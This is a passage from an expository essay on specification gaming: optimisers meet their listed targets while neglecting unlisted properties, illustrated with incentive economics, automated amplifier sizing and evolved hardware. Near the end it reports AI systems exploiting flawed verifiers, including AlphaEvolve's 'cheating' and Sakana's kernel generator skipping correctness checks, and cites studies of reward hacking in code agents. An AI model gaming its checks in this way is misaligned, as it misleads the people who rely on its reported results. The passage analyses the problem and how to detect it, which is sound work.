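Here q is the share of outcomes that are safe, v is the required chance of ending in a safe one, and p is the chance that any given outcome is attainable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far v is from q. With q at 1% and v at 90%, D is about 5.5 bits. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which, the objective needs at least 5.5 million bits.

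That is less than a megabyte, so the formula alone doesn't make a safe objective impractical. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger problems, where specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and there are millions or billions of alternatives to cover. They also assume that learning about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. An amplifier is much more predictable, because making a width 1% larger barely changes its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most reported cases of reward hacking are benign, and they prove that limited optimisation can help. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information the designer supplies, some objective built from it improves on the starting point if the optimiser stays close enough to its initial behaviour.

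### Pay for measured tasks

Economists studied how pressure to raise a measured score affects employees before AI researchers studied how it affects search programs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure.

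In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for measured performance. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when she puts more effort into the other. Her aversion to risk is r, and the random error in the measurement is σ². The formula assumes that she does some of each task, so she must have some motivation to do the unmeasured one without extra pay.

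If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1 and there is no measurement error, the rate the employer should pay for the measured work is α = 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks don't interact, the rate is 1, the full value of that work. If they compete for the worker's time, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5. If doing one makes the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.5, it rises to 1.5. If the tasks compete, again with C₁₂ = 0.5, and the unmeasured one is worth three times as much, the rate is −0.5, so the employer should charge the worker for doing more of the measured task. Whether a partial measure causes harm therefore depends on both what it leaves out and how the tasks interact.

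Holmstrom and Milgrom then take an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to her without some attention to the unmeasured part, and an hour spent on either part is equally tiring for the contractor. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into it, so the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. A fixed sum works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide that time as the homeowner asks.

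A contractor on a fixed wage is indifferent between ways of spending his day, so he is willing to do what the homeowner prefers. A search program has no such willingness. If the cost function is constant, all designs score the same and a particle swarm returns an arbitrary one. An employer can protect unmeasured work by weakening the incentive, but an engineer can't get a well-designed amplifier by removing the objective.

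Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI systems. They assume that a system divides a fixed budget of effort between several aspects of quality, and that its evaluators measure only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the measurements, rather than the designer's aims, drive the system's behaviour. An unmeasured aspect keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, which is a smaller fraction than any measured aspect keeps. They prove that the unmeasured aspect receives less effort than it should.

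In the current-sharing example, if the measured parts have the right weights and λ is 0.5, the weight on √c is also 0.5, and the best split is about (5.33, 5.33, 1.33), with a true value of 5.77. When λ is 0.9, c falls to 0.06 and the true value falls to 5.13. A particle swarm corresponds to a λ of exactly 1, which gives (6, 6, 0).

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural outcome, not a bug that developers can correct. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that each aspect of quality depends only on the effort spent on it and that all effort comes from one budget. These assumptions rule out cases where work on a measured task also helps an unmeasured one, which the economists' formula allows.

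### When leaving a property out does no harm

The pressure to lower an unlisted property disappears if that property uses nothing the listed ones need. Suppose the noise-reducing part of the circuit had its own supply of four units, which the other parts couldn't use. Lowering c would then not improve the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same arrangement in schools, where one teacher could teach basic skills and another higher-level thinking, at different times of day. Even with a separate supply, the search could return a design that wastes the four units, because the objective is the same whether the noise-reducing part uses all of them or none.

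An omission is also harmless if the property improves along with a listed one. An engineer who lists phase margin may not need to list ringing, since ringing is usually caused by low phase margin. The connection protects against both mechanisms, because designs that score well tend to have the unlisted property too. But it has to hold in the designs the search visits, which can be unlike those where the engineer learnt it. Ringing can also have other causes, which listing phase margin does not address.

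A property is safest when every candidate is built to have it. In a current mirror, the two transistors should have the same length, and their widths should be in the same ratio as the currents. Schwencker and colleagues enforce this rule by linking the sizes, so that changing one automatically changes the other. Their amplifier has 35 such equalities, which reduce the 44 sizes to nine that the search can vary independently. A property with the same value in every candidate could at most add a constant to each score, and as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, adding a constant doesn't change which candidate ranks highest.

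Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for their robot. If it can visit only states in which every unlisted attribute keeps its starting value, and its objective is the human's utility with those values filled in, then every gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility. The result still may not be the best available. With c fixed at 4, the current-sharing search ends at (4, 4, 4), the true optimum, but with c fixed at 1 it ends at (5.5, 5.5, 1), where the true value is 5.69. The harder problem, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, is to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has identified.

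Finally, the search may stop before it does any damage. The algorithm that Schwencker and colleagues use ends once the remaining error is within a set tolerance, so it doesn't go on to trade other properties for more bandwidth than the engineer wanted. In the table for the current-sharing example, stopping at an objective of 4.00 gives the best design of all, but only if the search takes the right route. The design (4, 4, 0) also has an objective of 4.00, and its true value is only 4.00 because it leaves four units of current unused. Stopping early limits the pressure on properties that carry no weight, but the objective is still indifferent to them.

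### How well the theorem fits a circuit

The assumption that lowering one attribute always makes room for another is only partly true of circuits. Power and area are shared resources, and many properties draw on one or the other. But an engineer controls noise and gain through transistor sizes, and each size affects several properties at once. The nine free sizes in the amplifier of Schwencker and colleagues determine all its properties, including gain, noise and offset, so these can vary in at most nine independent directions. There may be no change in the sizes that makes noise slightly worse and gain slightly better while leaving the other listed properties alone. The proof that unlisted attributes fall to their floors requires such an exchange. In a circuit, an unlisted property can therefore end up anywhere between its best and worst values.

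Unlimited loss doesn't carry over either, because the search keeps each width and length between a minimum and a maximum, and a property normally has a finite worst value over such a range. This limit helps little in practice, since an amplifier that oscillates is useless even if its phase margin could have been lower.

The theorem also requires an objective that keeps rising with every listed attribute. If a cost function counts only shortfalls, its bandwidth term affects the search only while the design is too slow. After that, the pressure comes from the quantities the engineer wants to keep reducing, usually power and area, and it falls on any property that takes power or area to maintain. If the cost function has no terms for such quantities, then once a design meets every limit, nothing in the function pushes the search to give up unlisted properties or to keep them. The engineer's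 own preferences may level off as well. If she has no use for phase margin beyond 70 degrees, a fall from 90 to 75 doesn't matter to her, although the model would count it as a loss.

Complete optimisation is rare, and MathWorks' default swarm run stopped far short of it. The proof depends only on the objective's final value, so it doesn't matter that a swarm jumps between designs while the robot in the theorem moves continuously.

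For circuits, the prediction is therefore weaker than the theorem's. A property without weight should tend to get worse when it competes with something the search is still improving, by an amount that depends on the circuit. Consistent with this, when Ghosh and colleagues repaired their two-stage amplifier by raising the targets for bandwidth and other properties, it lost surplus gain, which had no weight.

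## Circuits that met every target and were still badly designed

In 1999, Schwencker and colleagues sized their 22-transistor amplifier twice in a simulator. Both runs had the same starting design, search method and five targets. In one run, the search also had to obey the basic design rules for the circuit's transistors. In the other, it only had to keep each size between a minimum and a maximum. Comparing the two runs directly tests what happens to properties that nobody specifies.

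| Quantity | Target | Sized with the rules | Sized without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | at least 75 dB | 74.7 dB | 75.5 dB |
| Bandwidth | at least 54 MHz | 54.1 MHz | 53.9 MHz |
| Phase margin | at least 70° | 69.9° | 69.9° |
| Slew rate | at least 42 V/µs | 41.9 V/µs | 42.6 V/µs |
| Power | at most 1.7 mW | 1.71 mW | 1.71 mW |
| Broken design rules | none | 0 | 7 |

Schwencker and colleagues count both amplifiers as meeting the specification because neither misses a target by more than 0.6%. An engineer who saw only the five listed quantities would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

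The starting design was poor and already broke six rules. A search that didn't enforce the rules increased the amplifier's bandwidth almost sevenfold and its slew rate nearly tenfold, and the resulting design broke seven. Most of the 165 inequality rules still held, but an amplifier needs to satisfy all of them.

The run without the rules probably also had help from the 35 equalities that link matched transistors. Schwencker and colleagues report 45 sensitivity calculations over five iterations with the rules and 126 over fourteen iterations without them, or nine per iteration in both cases. This suggests that both runs varied the same nine sizes, and so kept the equalities. If so, the run without the rules broke seven of them even though much of the circuit's symmetry was already built in. It also took nearly an hour on a 1990s workstation, compared with 20 minutes for the run with the rules.

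At each iteration, the search method calculated how strongly each size affected each of the five quantities, used those slopes to predict a better set of sizes, and took a smaller step if the simulator showed that the prediction was poor. This gave it much more information than a particle swarm, which receives one number per design. None of the extra information concerned the design rules, so the fault came from the objective, and replacing a swarm with a gradient-based search would not fix it.

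### What the broken rules do to the amplifier

Schwencker and colleagues single out three transistors whose *effective gate voltage* was too low. A transistor starts to conduct properly when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and the effective gate voltage is the amount by which it exceeds that threshold. In saturation, the current is roughly proportional to the square of this amount. If two supposedly identical transistors have thresholds that differ by ΔV, their currents therefore differ by a fraction of about

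2ΔV / V_eff

where V_eff is the effective gate voltage. For a threshold difference of 5 millivolts, the currents differ by about 5% when V_eff is 200 millivolts and by about 10% when it is 100. The manufacturing error is the same in both cases, but the sizing determines how much it matters. (At very low voltages the square law fails and the error grows more slowly.)

The rules also require saturation, which means that the voltage between a transistor's drain and source terminals is larger than its effective gate voltage. Below that point, the transistor's current also depends strongly on the drain voltage, so a current mirror no longer copies current accurately when its output voltage changes.

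To show the effect of mismatch, Schwencker and colleagues measured *common-mode rejection*. An operational amplifier has two inputs and should amplify only the difference between them. If interference raises both inputs by the same amount, the output should not change. In practice a little gets through, partly because the two halves of the circuit are never exactly alike. Common-mode rejection is the gain for a difference between the inputs divided by the gain for a change they share, so a higher value is better.

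In simulations of 100 copies of each amplifier with randomly varied thresholds, common-mode rejection averaged 98.6 dB for the amplifier sized with the rules and 92.2 dB for the one sized without them. At these averages, one volt of interference on both inputs would have the same effect as a false signal of 12 microvolts in the first amplifier and 25 microvolts in the second.

The copies varied a lot, with standard deviations of 9.6 and 9.7 dB. The 6.4 dB difference between the averages is still nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the values follow a normal distribution, a random copy of the unsound amplifier would beat a random copy of the sound one about a third of the time.

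An average of 92.2 dB is also respectable in itself. *AnalogScout* (Long and Zhu, 2026) sets a target of only 60 dB for an amplifier of the same general type, made in a different process. The measured harm is therefore moderate, and its importance depends on the application. With a limit of 80 dB and the same normal distribution, about 3% of the sound copies would fail, compared with 10% of the unsound ones.

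Popuri's *Bias-driven Robust Analog Circuit Sizing Scheme* reports that better biasing cut the standard deviations of circuit specifications by up to 100% and distortion by 10 to 100%. Biasing means setting the steady voltages and currents at which each transistor works. The direction agrees with the mismatch results of Schwencker and colleagues, but the upper figures are hard to take literally, because a 100% reduction would leave no variation or distortion at all.

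### Indifference or pressure

The two amplifiers also help distinguish the two ways a search can lose an unlisted property. Pressure from the listed targets is a plausible cause here. Lowering the effective gate voltage of an amplifier's input transistors gives more bandwidth for the same current, so a search for high bandwidth at low power might lower it.

However, the amplifier sized with all 165 rules reached practically the same bandwidth with the same power, so obeying the rules did not meaningfully worsen anything in the specification. Indifference is therefore the better explanation for this circuit, since good and bad amplifiers both met the targets and nothing in the search favoured the good ones. Tighter targets could have produced pressure too. With a low enough power limit, the rules might have excluded every amplifier that was fast enough, and the engineer would have had to choose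 between obeying the rules and meeting the targets.

### Scoring the two amplifiers

Schwencker and colleagues did not use a weighted sum of shortfalls, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. The table shows the results of applying the relative-shortfall formula, with equal weights, to both finished amplifiers.

| Quantity | Shortfall with the rules | Shortfall without the rules |
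|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.0040 | 0 |
| Bandwidth | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Phase margin | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Slew rate | 0.0024 | 0 |
| Power | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| Total cost | 0.0137 | 0.0092 |

The amplifier that breaks seven rules has the lower cost, so a search that minimised this sum would choose it over the sound one. But the gap is so small that rounding could account for it. Schwencker and colleagues give power to the nearest hundredth of a milliwatt, so the two amplifiers' power could differ by almost that much, which would change the cost by up to 0.0059. The safest reading is that the sum doesn't distinguish between the two amplifiers.

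Changing the weights can reverse the order. Phase margin and power contribute equally to both totals, so their weights make no difference. The sound amplifier has the lower cost only if

0.00185 × w_bandwidth > 0.00400 × w_gain + 0.00238 × w_slew

With gain and slew rate each given a weight of 1, the sound amplifier scores higher only if bandwidth has a weight of more than about 3.4. An engineer who cared a great deal about bandwidth might choose such a weight, but it would select the sound amplifier because its bandwidth is 0.2 MHz higher. The same weight could just as easily select an unsound amplifier in another pair.

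Penalising surplus as well as shortfall also reverses the order. If the cost function is the square root of the summed squares of the relative errors, the sound amplifier scores about 0.008 and the unsound one about 0.017. But the formula favours the sound amplifier mainly because the unsound one's slew rate is 1.4% above target. A faster output is not a defect here, and it is unrelated to the low gate voltages that make the circuit sensitive to mismatch.

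### Amplifiers sized by a swarm

There seems to be no well-documented case, with figures for both the targets and the failure, of a particle swarm producing a circuit, antenna or photonic device that met its targets but clearly failed on a property not included in them. The impedance matching of Park and colleagues' radio-frequency amplifier got somewhat worse, but not clearly enough to count as a failure.

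*Area Optimisation of Two Stage Miller Compensated Op-Amp in 65 nm* comes closer, because it reports several properties that the swarm did not measure. A swarm of 20 particles minimised the transistor area of an amplifier subject to limits on gain, bandwidth, phase margin, slew rate, power, noise and input range. The best design occupied 0.22 square micrometres, under the permitted 1, and met every limit in the ordinary simulation. The paper also reports results for 1,000 simulated copies that varied in manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature.

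| Property | Limit | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | at least 20 dB | 21.6 dB | 1.34 dB |
| Phase margin | at least 60° | 62.4° | 2.64° |
| Common-mode rejection | none | 35.5 dB | 9.1 dB |
| Rejection of disturbances on the positive supply | none | 20.8 dB | 2.9 dB |

The average gain and phase margin are only slightly above their limits. If both are normally distributed across the copies, about 12% of copies would have too little gain and 18% too little phase margin. The paper doesn't report how many copies failed, and it presents the design as a success.

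Common-mode rejection had no required minimum and averaged 35.5 dB, a ratio of only about 60. At that ratio, a volt of interference on both inputs would act like a false signal of 17 millivolts. The same program also sized amplifiers for two older manufacturing processes, this time with a 60 dB minimum for common-mode rejection, and reached 82.1 and 63.0 dB. The difference can't all be attributed to the minimum, because those amplifiers also had to have 50 or 60 dB of differential gain instead of 20, and differential gain is the numerator of the common-mode rejection ratio.

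The amplifiers for the older processes show more clearly that a search can use up any surplus above a required minimum. Other researchers had already used swarms to size amplifiers to the same limits, including a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. The new swarm achieved much smaller areas, but the phase margin was 45.0 degrees in both cases.

| Process | Earlier swarm: area | Earlier swarm: phase margin | New swarm: area | New swarm: phase margin |
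|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 265 µm² | 66.6° | 134 µm² | 45.0° |
| 180 nm | 28.5 µm² | 63.5° | 1.45 µm² | 45.0° |

Both new designs meet the listed targets exactly, with no phase margin to spare. If manufacturing variation raises phase margin as often as it lowers it, about half of the copies would fall below the 45-degree limit. The list didn't require manufactured copies to stay at or above 45 degrees, and the objective rewarded the search for using up any phase margin beyond the limit. An engineer sizing the amplifier by hand would normally leave some extra phase margin.

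### A much longer list

An obvious response is to list more properties and check them under more conditions. Long and Zhu did both. They sized three amplifiers to eleven specifications, including noise, settling time and common-mode rejection. Every design had to meet all eleven at nine *corners*, which are extreme combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. The objective was to minimise power use under typical conditions.

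The study compared a new search method with others. In the new method, a language model edits the circuit description, simple calculations from transistor tables set some of the sizes, and a numerical search refines the result. The others included CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adapts the spread of its random changes, and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past simulations and uses it to choose the next candidate. The new method reduced the median power of the simplest amplifier to 61.4 microwatts, compared with 124 for CMA-ES and 451 for the starting design.

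Long and Zhu then remeasured 156 designs with independent scripts, and 46 of them failed. Six missed a listed specification by at most 0.5%. The other 40 met every specification and failed only because a transistor came too close to leaving saturation. The final check required a margin of at least 50 millivolts at all nine corners, but the search had checked saturation only at the typical corner.

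The 1999 run broke the same kind of design rule. This time the list included the rule, but only for part of the operating range. About a quarter of the re-measured designs had the fault, even though the list was more than twice as long as the one from 1999 and the language model was given the transistors that failed the check at the typical corner.

Long and Zhu found no direct harm from the small saturation margins, since all 40 designs met their limits for gain, noise, stability and the rest at every corner. But the margin exists to protect against effects that the nine corners do not cover. They also tested 500 randomly mismatched copies of the best design for each amplifier. The simplest amplifier passed all the final checks. The best folded-cascode design, from the same family as the amplifier of Schwencker and colleagues, failed the second measurement, and 91.4% of its copies worked,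 short of the required 95%.

If pressure from the power objective caused the small margins, methods that saved more power should have produced more failures. The data give little support for this. The new method used 43% less power than CMA-ES on average but failed at almost the same rate, in 29 of 111 designs compared with 3 of 12. Two other methods based on language models failed more often, in 14 of 31 designs, although their designs used more power than the new method's on the two amplifiers where Long and Zhu tried them. The samples are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction, but the lack of any reward for larger margins would be enough to explain the result.

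### A tone detector that depended on its chip

All the results so far came from a simulator, so errors in its models could explain some of the faults. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, instead tested every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has small logic cells that a computer can reconnect by loading a new pattern of bits. Thompson used 100 of these cells, controlled by 1,800 bits.

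The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer than that.

A *genetic algorithm* did the searching. It starts with a population of random designs, keeps the better ones more often than the worse ones, and makes new designs by combining and randomly altering them. Thompson used a population of 50. For each candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score to maximise was

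score = (1/10) × |k₁ × S₁ − k₂ × S₁₀|

where S₁ is the total for the 1 kilohertz bursts and S₁₀ the total for the 10 kilohertz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, and Thompson had to measure them carefully. With both set to 1, small errors in the voltage measurement gave some credit to circuits that simply connected the input to the output, and the search could not get away from those useless designs.

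Because the formula took an absolute value, a circuit scored the same whichever tone gave the high output. Partway through the run, the best circuit switched from one arrangement to the other. Scoring both arrangements equally was deliberate and harmless, since either would solve the problem and allowing both made a solution easier to find.

The run took two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. Thompson then held the output of one cell after another constant to find out which cells mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, effects that digital designers normally try to exclude.

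The circuit worked perfectly at the temperatures it was exposed to during the run, a ten-degree range centred on about 31 °C. At 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kilohertz tone sometimes dropped to zero, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kilohertz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. When Thompson loaded the design into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse in later tests on a second chip of the same model.

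Nothing in the score rewarded working at other temperatures or on other silicon, and Thompson did not find the result surprising. He wanted to see what evolution would do without the usual restrictions, and it produced a remarkably small circuit. The search also adapted to new silicon more easily than accounts of the experiment sometimes imply. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new part of the chip, and 100 more generations produced a perfect circuit there. But when Thompson moved that population back to the original cells, the best design again lost performance, so it still depended on the silicon where it had evolved.

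Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found a stronger dependence on the individual chip when they used a modern type of FPGA. They first loaded a hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and it ran on all of them at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output died, though the circuit recovered when it cooled.

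The best evolved oscillator also pulsed irregularly, even on its own chip. The score depended only on how close the number of pulses in one second came to a target, so evenly spaced pulses earned no more than irregular ones. When Whitley and colleagues kept sampling the circuit, its measured frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 hertz. They suggest that one second of testing may have been too short, but they also consider other causes, including the steep shape of the score.

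### An oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a score that added two quantities, as a weighted-sum objective does. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The genetic algorithm could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of programmable switches, but it had no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing.

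Layzell's early attempts failed because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. If the score rewards only oscillation, nearly every random circuit scores zero and the search has nothing to improve. He therefore added a reward for the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the output strength, f is the average measured frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. When the measured frequency was 60 hertz or less, the score was just a, so that the circuit couldn't earn credit for picking up the 50-hertz mains hum.

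Layzell had thus foreseen one outside signal and excluded it. Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score.

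The circuits used copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These tracks were connected to an open switch with such a high resistance that the output voltage of many of the circuits changed when a person's hand came near. The score measured the strength and frequency of the output but not where the signal came from. An oscillator by definition generates its own signal, which may be why nobody thought to list that as a requirement.

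The genuine oscillators also had weaknesses that the targets didn't cover. When the experimenters replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, or 7.5 kilohertz in a circuit that had been within 250 hertz of its target. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because the oscilloscope was acting as part of the circuit.

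## Checking an optimised design for what was not measured

Layzell looked at his circuits' output on an oscilloscope, which played no part in the score, and discovered that some of them were receiving radio signals. A check from outside the search can catch such faults because the search has not selected designs for passing it. It can also be much slower than the tests inside the search, because it only has to be run on the finished design. Running a ten-minute test on all 13,475 candidate amplifiers in a swarm run, one after another, would take about three months. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks.

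### Repeating the simulation

Some scores contain random error, because the simulated test uses random inputs or the bench equipment picks up noise. The design with the best score then tends to be one whose error was favourable. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose that n designs are equally good and that their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. On average, the best-looking design appears better than it is by

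σ × ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. This comes to 0.85σ for three designs, 1.5σ for ten, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. If each measurement of gain has an error of 0.5 dB, the best of 100 equal amplifiers will read about 1.25 dB too high.

The effect shrinks when the designs' true values are further apart. For three alternatives, Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives an expected disappointment of 0.85σ when the true values are equal, 0.54σ when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07σ when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22σ for the middle case because of a mistake in its simulation.

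The remedy is to simulate the winning design again with fresh random numbers and discard its old score. This check is especially important for a particle swarm, which in its basic form never re-simulates the best positions it has stored, so a design with a lucky score can remain the group's best for the rest of the run. Where new measurements are hard to obtain, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected before seeing it.

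Fresh random numbers help only if the simulation has a random element, which an ordinary SPICE run does not, and if they vary whatever the design depends on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from evolutionary search. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn by reward and punishment which objects were safe to eat. The experimenters changed the poisonous objects at random in every generation, but always presented food and poison alternately. High-scoring networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. New random objects would not have exposed this trick, but presenting food and poison in random order eliminated it.

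### Using a different simulator

Running the same simulation again repeats its errors. To find them, the engineer simulates the finished design with a different program, or with the same program at finer settings, and compares the listed values. A large change in any of them suggests that the score depended on an error.

Karl Sims's virtual swimmers, which Lehman and colleagues describe, show how a search can exploit such an error. Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for typical movements, but errors built up in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors added false energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

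A mass on a spring shows why fast movement gains so much. If it swings back and forth at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds, Euler's method computes the new position and velocity from the old ones as

x ← x + hv

v ← v − hω²x

The energy should stay constant, but it grows by a factor of 1 + ω²h² at every step. With steps of h = 0.01 seconds, the energy of a slow swing at ω = 2 grows by about 4% each second, while that of a twitch at ω = 20 grows by a factor of about 50. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the twitch's energy grows by a factor of only 1.5 each second. Rerunning the winning swimmer with shorter steps would therefore show a large loss of speed.

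The simulator for Nick Cheney's soft robots took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, to save computing time. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

A finer time step doesn't catch every error. When Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The forces were too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over. (A 16-bit counter, for instance, holds numbers up to 65,535 and records 65,536 as zero.) As a result, the simulator sometimes computed a force of zero, which earned a perfect score for low stress on the aircraft and pilot.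 Feldt suspected the simulator because the problem should have been hard and he could find no fault in the search program.

A second simulator is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Any other program with the same energy formula would also have rated this arrangement as excellent. The physicists patched the model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

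Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions, so the accounts show how simulator exploitation happens but not how often. Ghosh and colleagues provide a better indication of frequency for one kind of fast simulator. Of the 700 amplifiers they sized with equations, 117 missed a target when simulated in SPICE.

### When the checker is a program

In mathematics and programming, the simulator is replaced by a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a proposed answer obeys the rules and scores it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In this Google DeepMind system, language models repeatedly rewrite programs and a verifier scores their output. The paper reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some verifiers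 tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

The gaps between test points are easy to exploit. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere from 0 to 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points and −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing catches this function but not cos(40πx). A limit on steepness prevents the problem, because if the function can't change by more than L per unit of x and the points are h apart, a value above Lh/2 at every point guarantees that the function is positive throughout.

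Georgiev and colleagues checked some constructions in finite geometry without relying on the original verifier. They had another AI system derive a formula for the size of the sets that AlphaEvolve had found, then compared the formula's predictions with the actual sizes. In one case, a further system turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare, so they checked the proof by hand. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

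In February 2025, Sakana AI had to correct its claims about an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana had reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the code that scored the kernels, so some kernels skipped the check for correct results that this code was supposed to run. The company's post on the *AI CUDA Engineer* credits an outside reader who tested the kernels.

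A check also loses its value once the search selects designs for passing it. In another account that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment that always supplied the same inputs, and deleted any that copied faster. Programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but programs still passed by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying.

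An engineer can avoid this by keeping at least one test out of the search, as developers also do when they evaluate language models before release. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the problem by following thousands of runs in which AI systems optimise code, including kernels, and testing the results on real tasks held back from the systems. When the visible score rises but performance on the held-back tasks doesn't, the score is no longer a good guide.

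### Sweeping the operating range

The next check is to simulate the design across the temperatures, supply voltages and input levels it will meet in use. Mukherjee, Carley and Rutenbar (1994), in *Synthesis of Manufacturable Analog Circuits*, show an automatically sized amplifier that meets its gain target at the nominal supply of 5.0 volts. Several of its transistors are close to leaving saturation, so a small drop in the supply greatly reduces the gain. An amplifier designed by hand does not have this weakness. On a larger amplifier, the automatic design met the output swing requirement at 5.0 volts but missed it throughout the lower half of the permitted supply range of 4.5 to 5.5 volts.

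Tests that change one condition at a time can miss a fault. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared two versions of a small amplifier, one sized only for nominal conditions and one sized for the whole range of supply voltages. At the usual input of 2.5 volts, the first version's gain was no more sensitive to the supply voltage than the second's. The two versions differed when the input was at its maximum of 3.75 volts and the supply was low.

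Testing every combination of extremes would have caught this, but the number of these combinations, or corners, doubles with each added condition. Six conditions give 2⁶ = 64 corners, and twenty give more than a million. Testing only the corners can also miss the worst case. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a temperature-compensated voltage reference, whose largest error can fall in the middle of the temperature range. A sweep that includes intermediate temperatures would show this error.

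### Simulating many copies

Monte Carlo analysis simulates many copies of the design with random manufacturing differences. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent copies all work is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with 100 successes at 95% confidence, set

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

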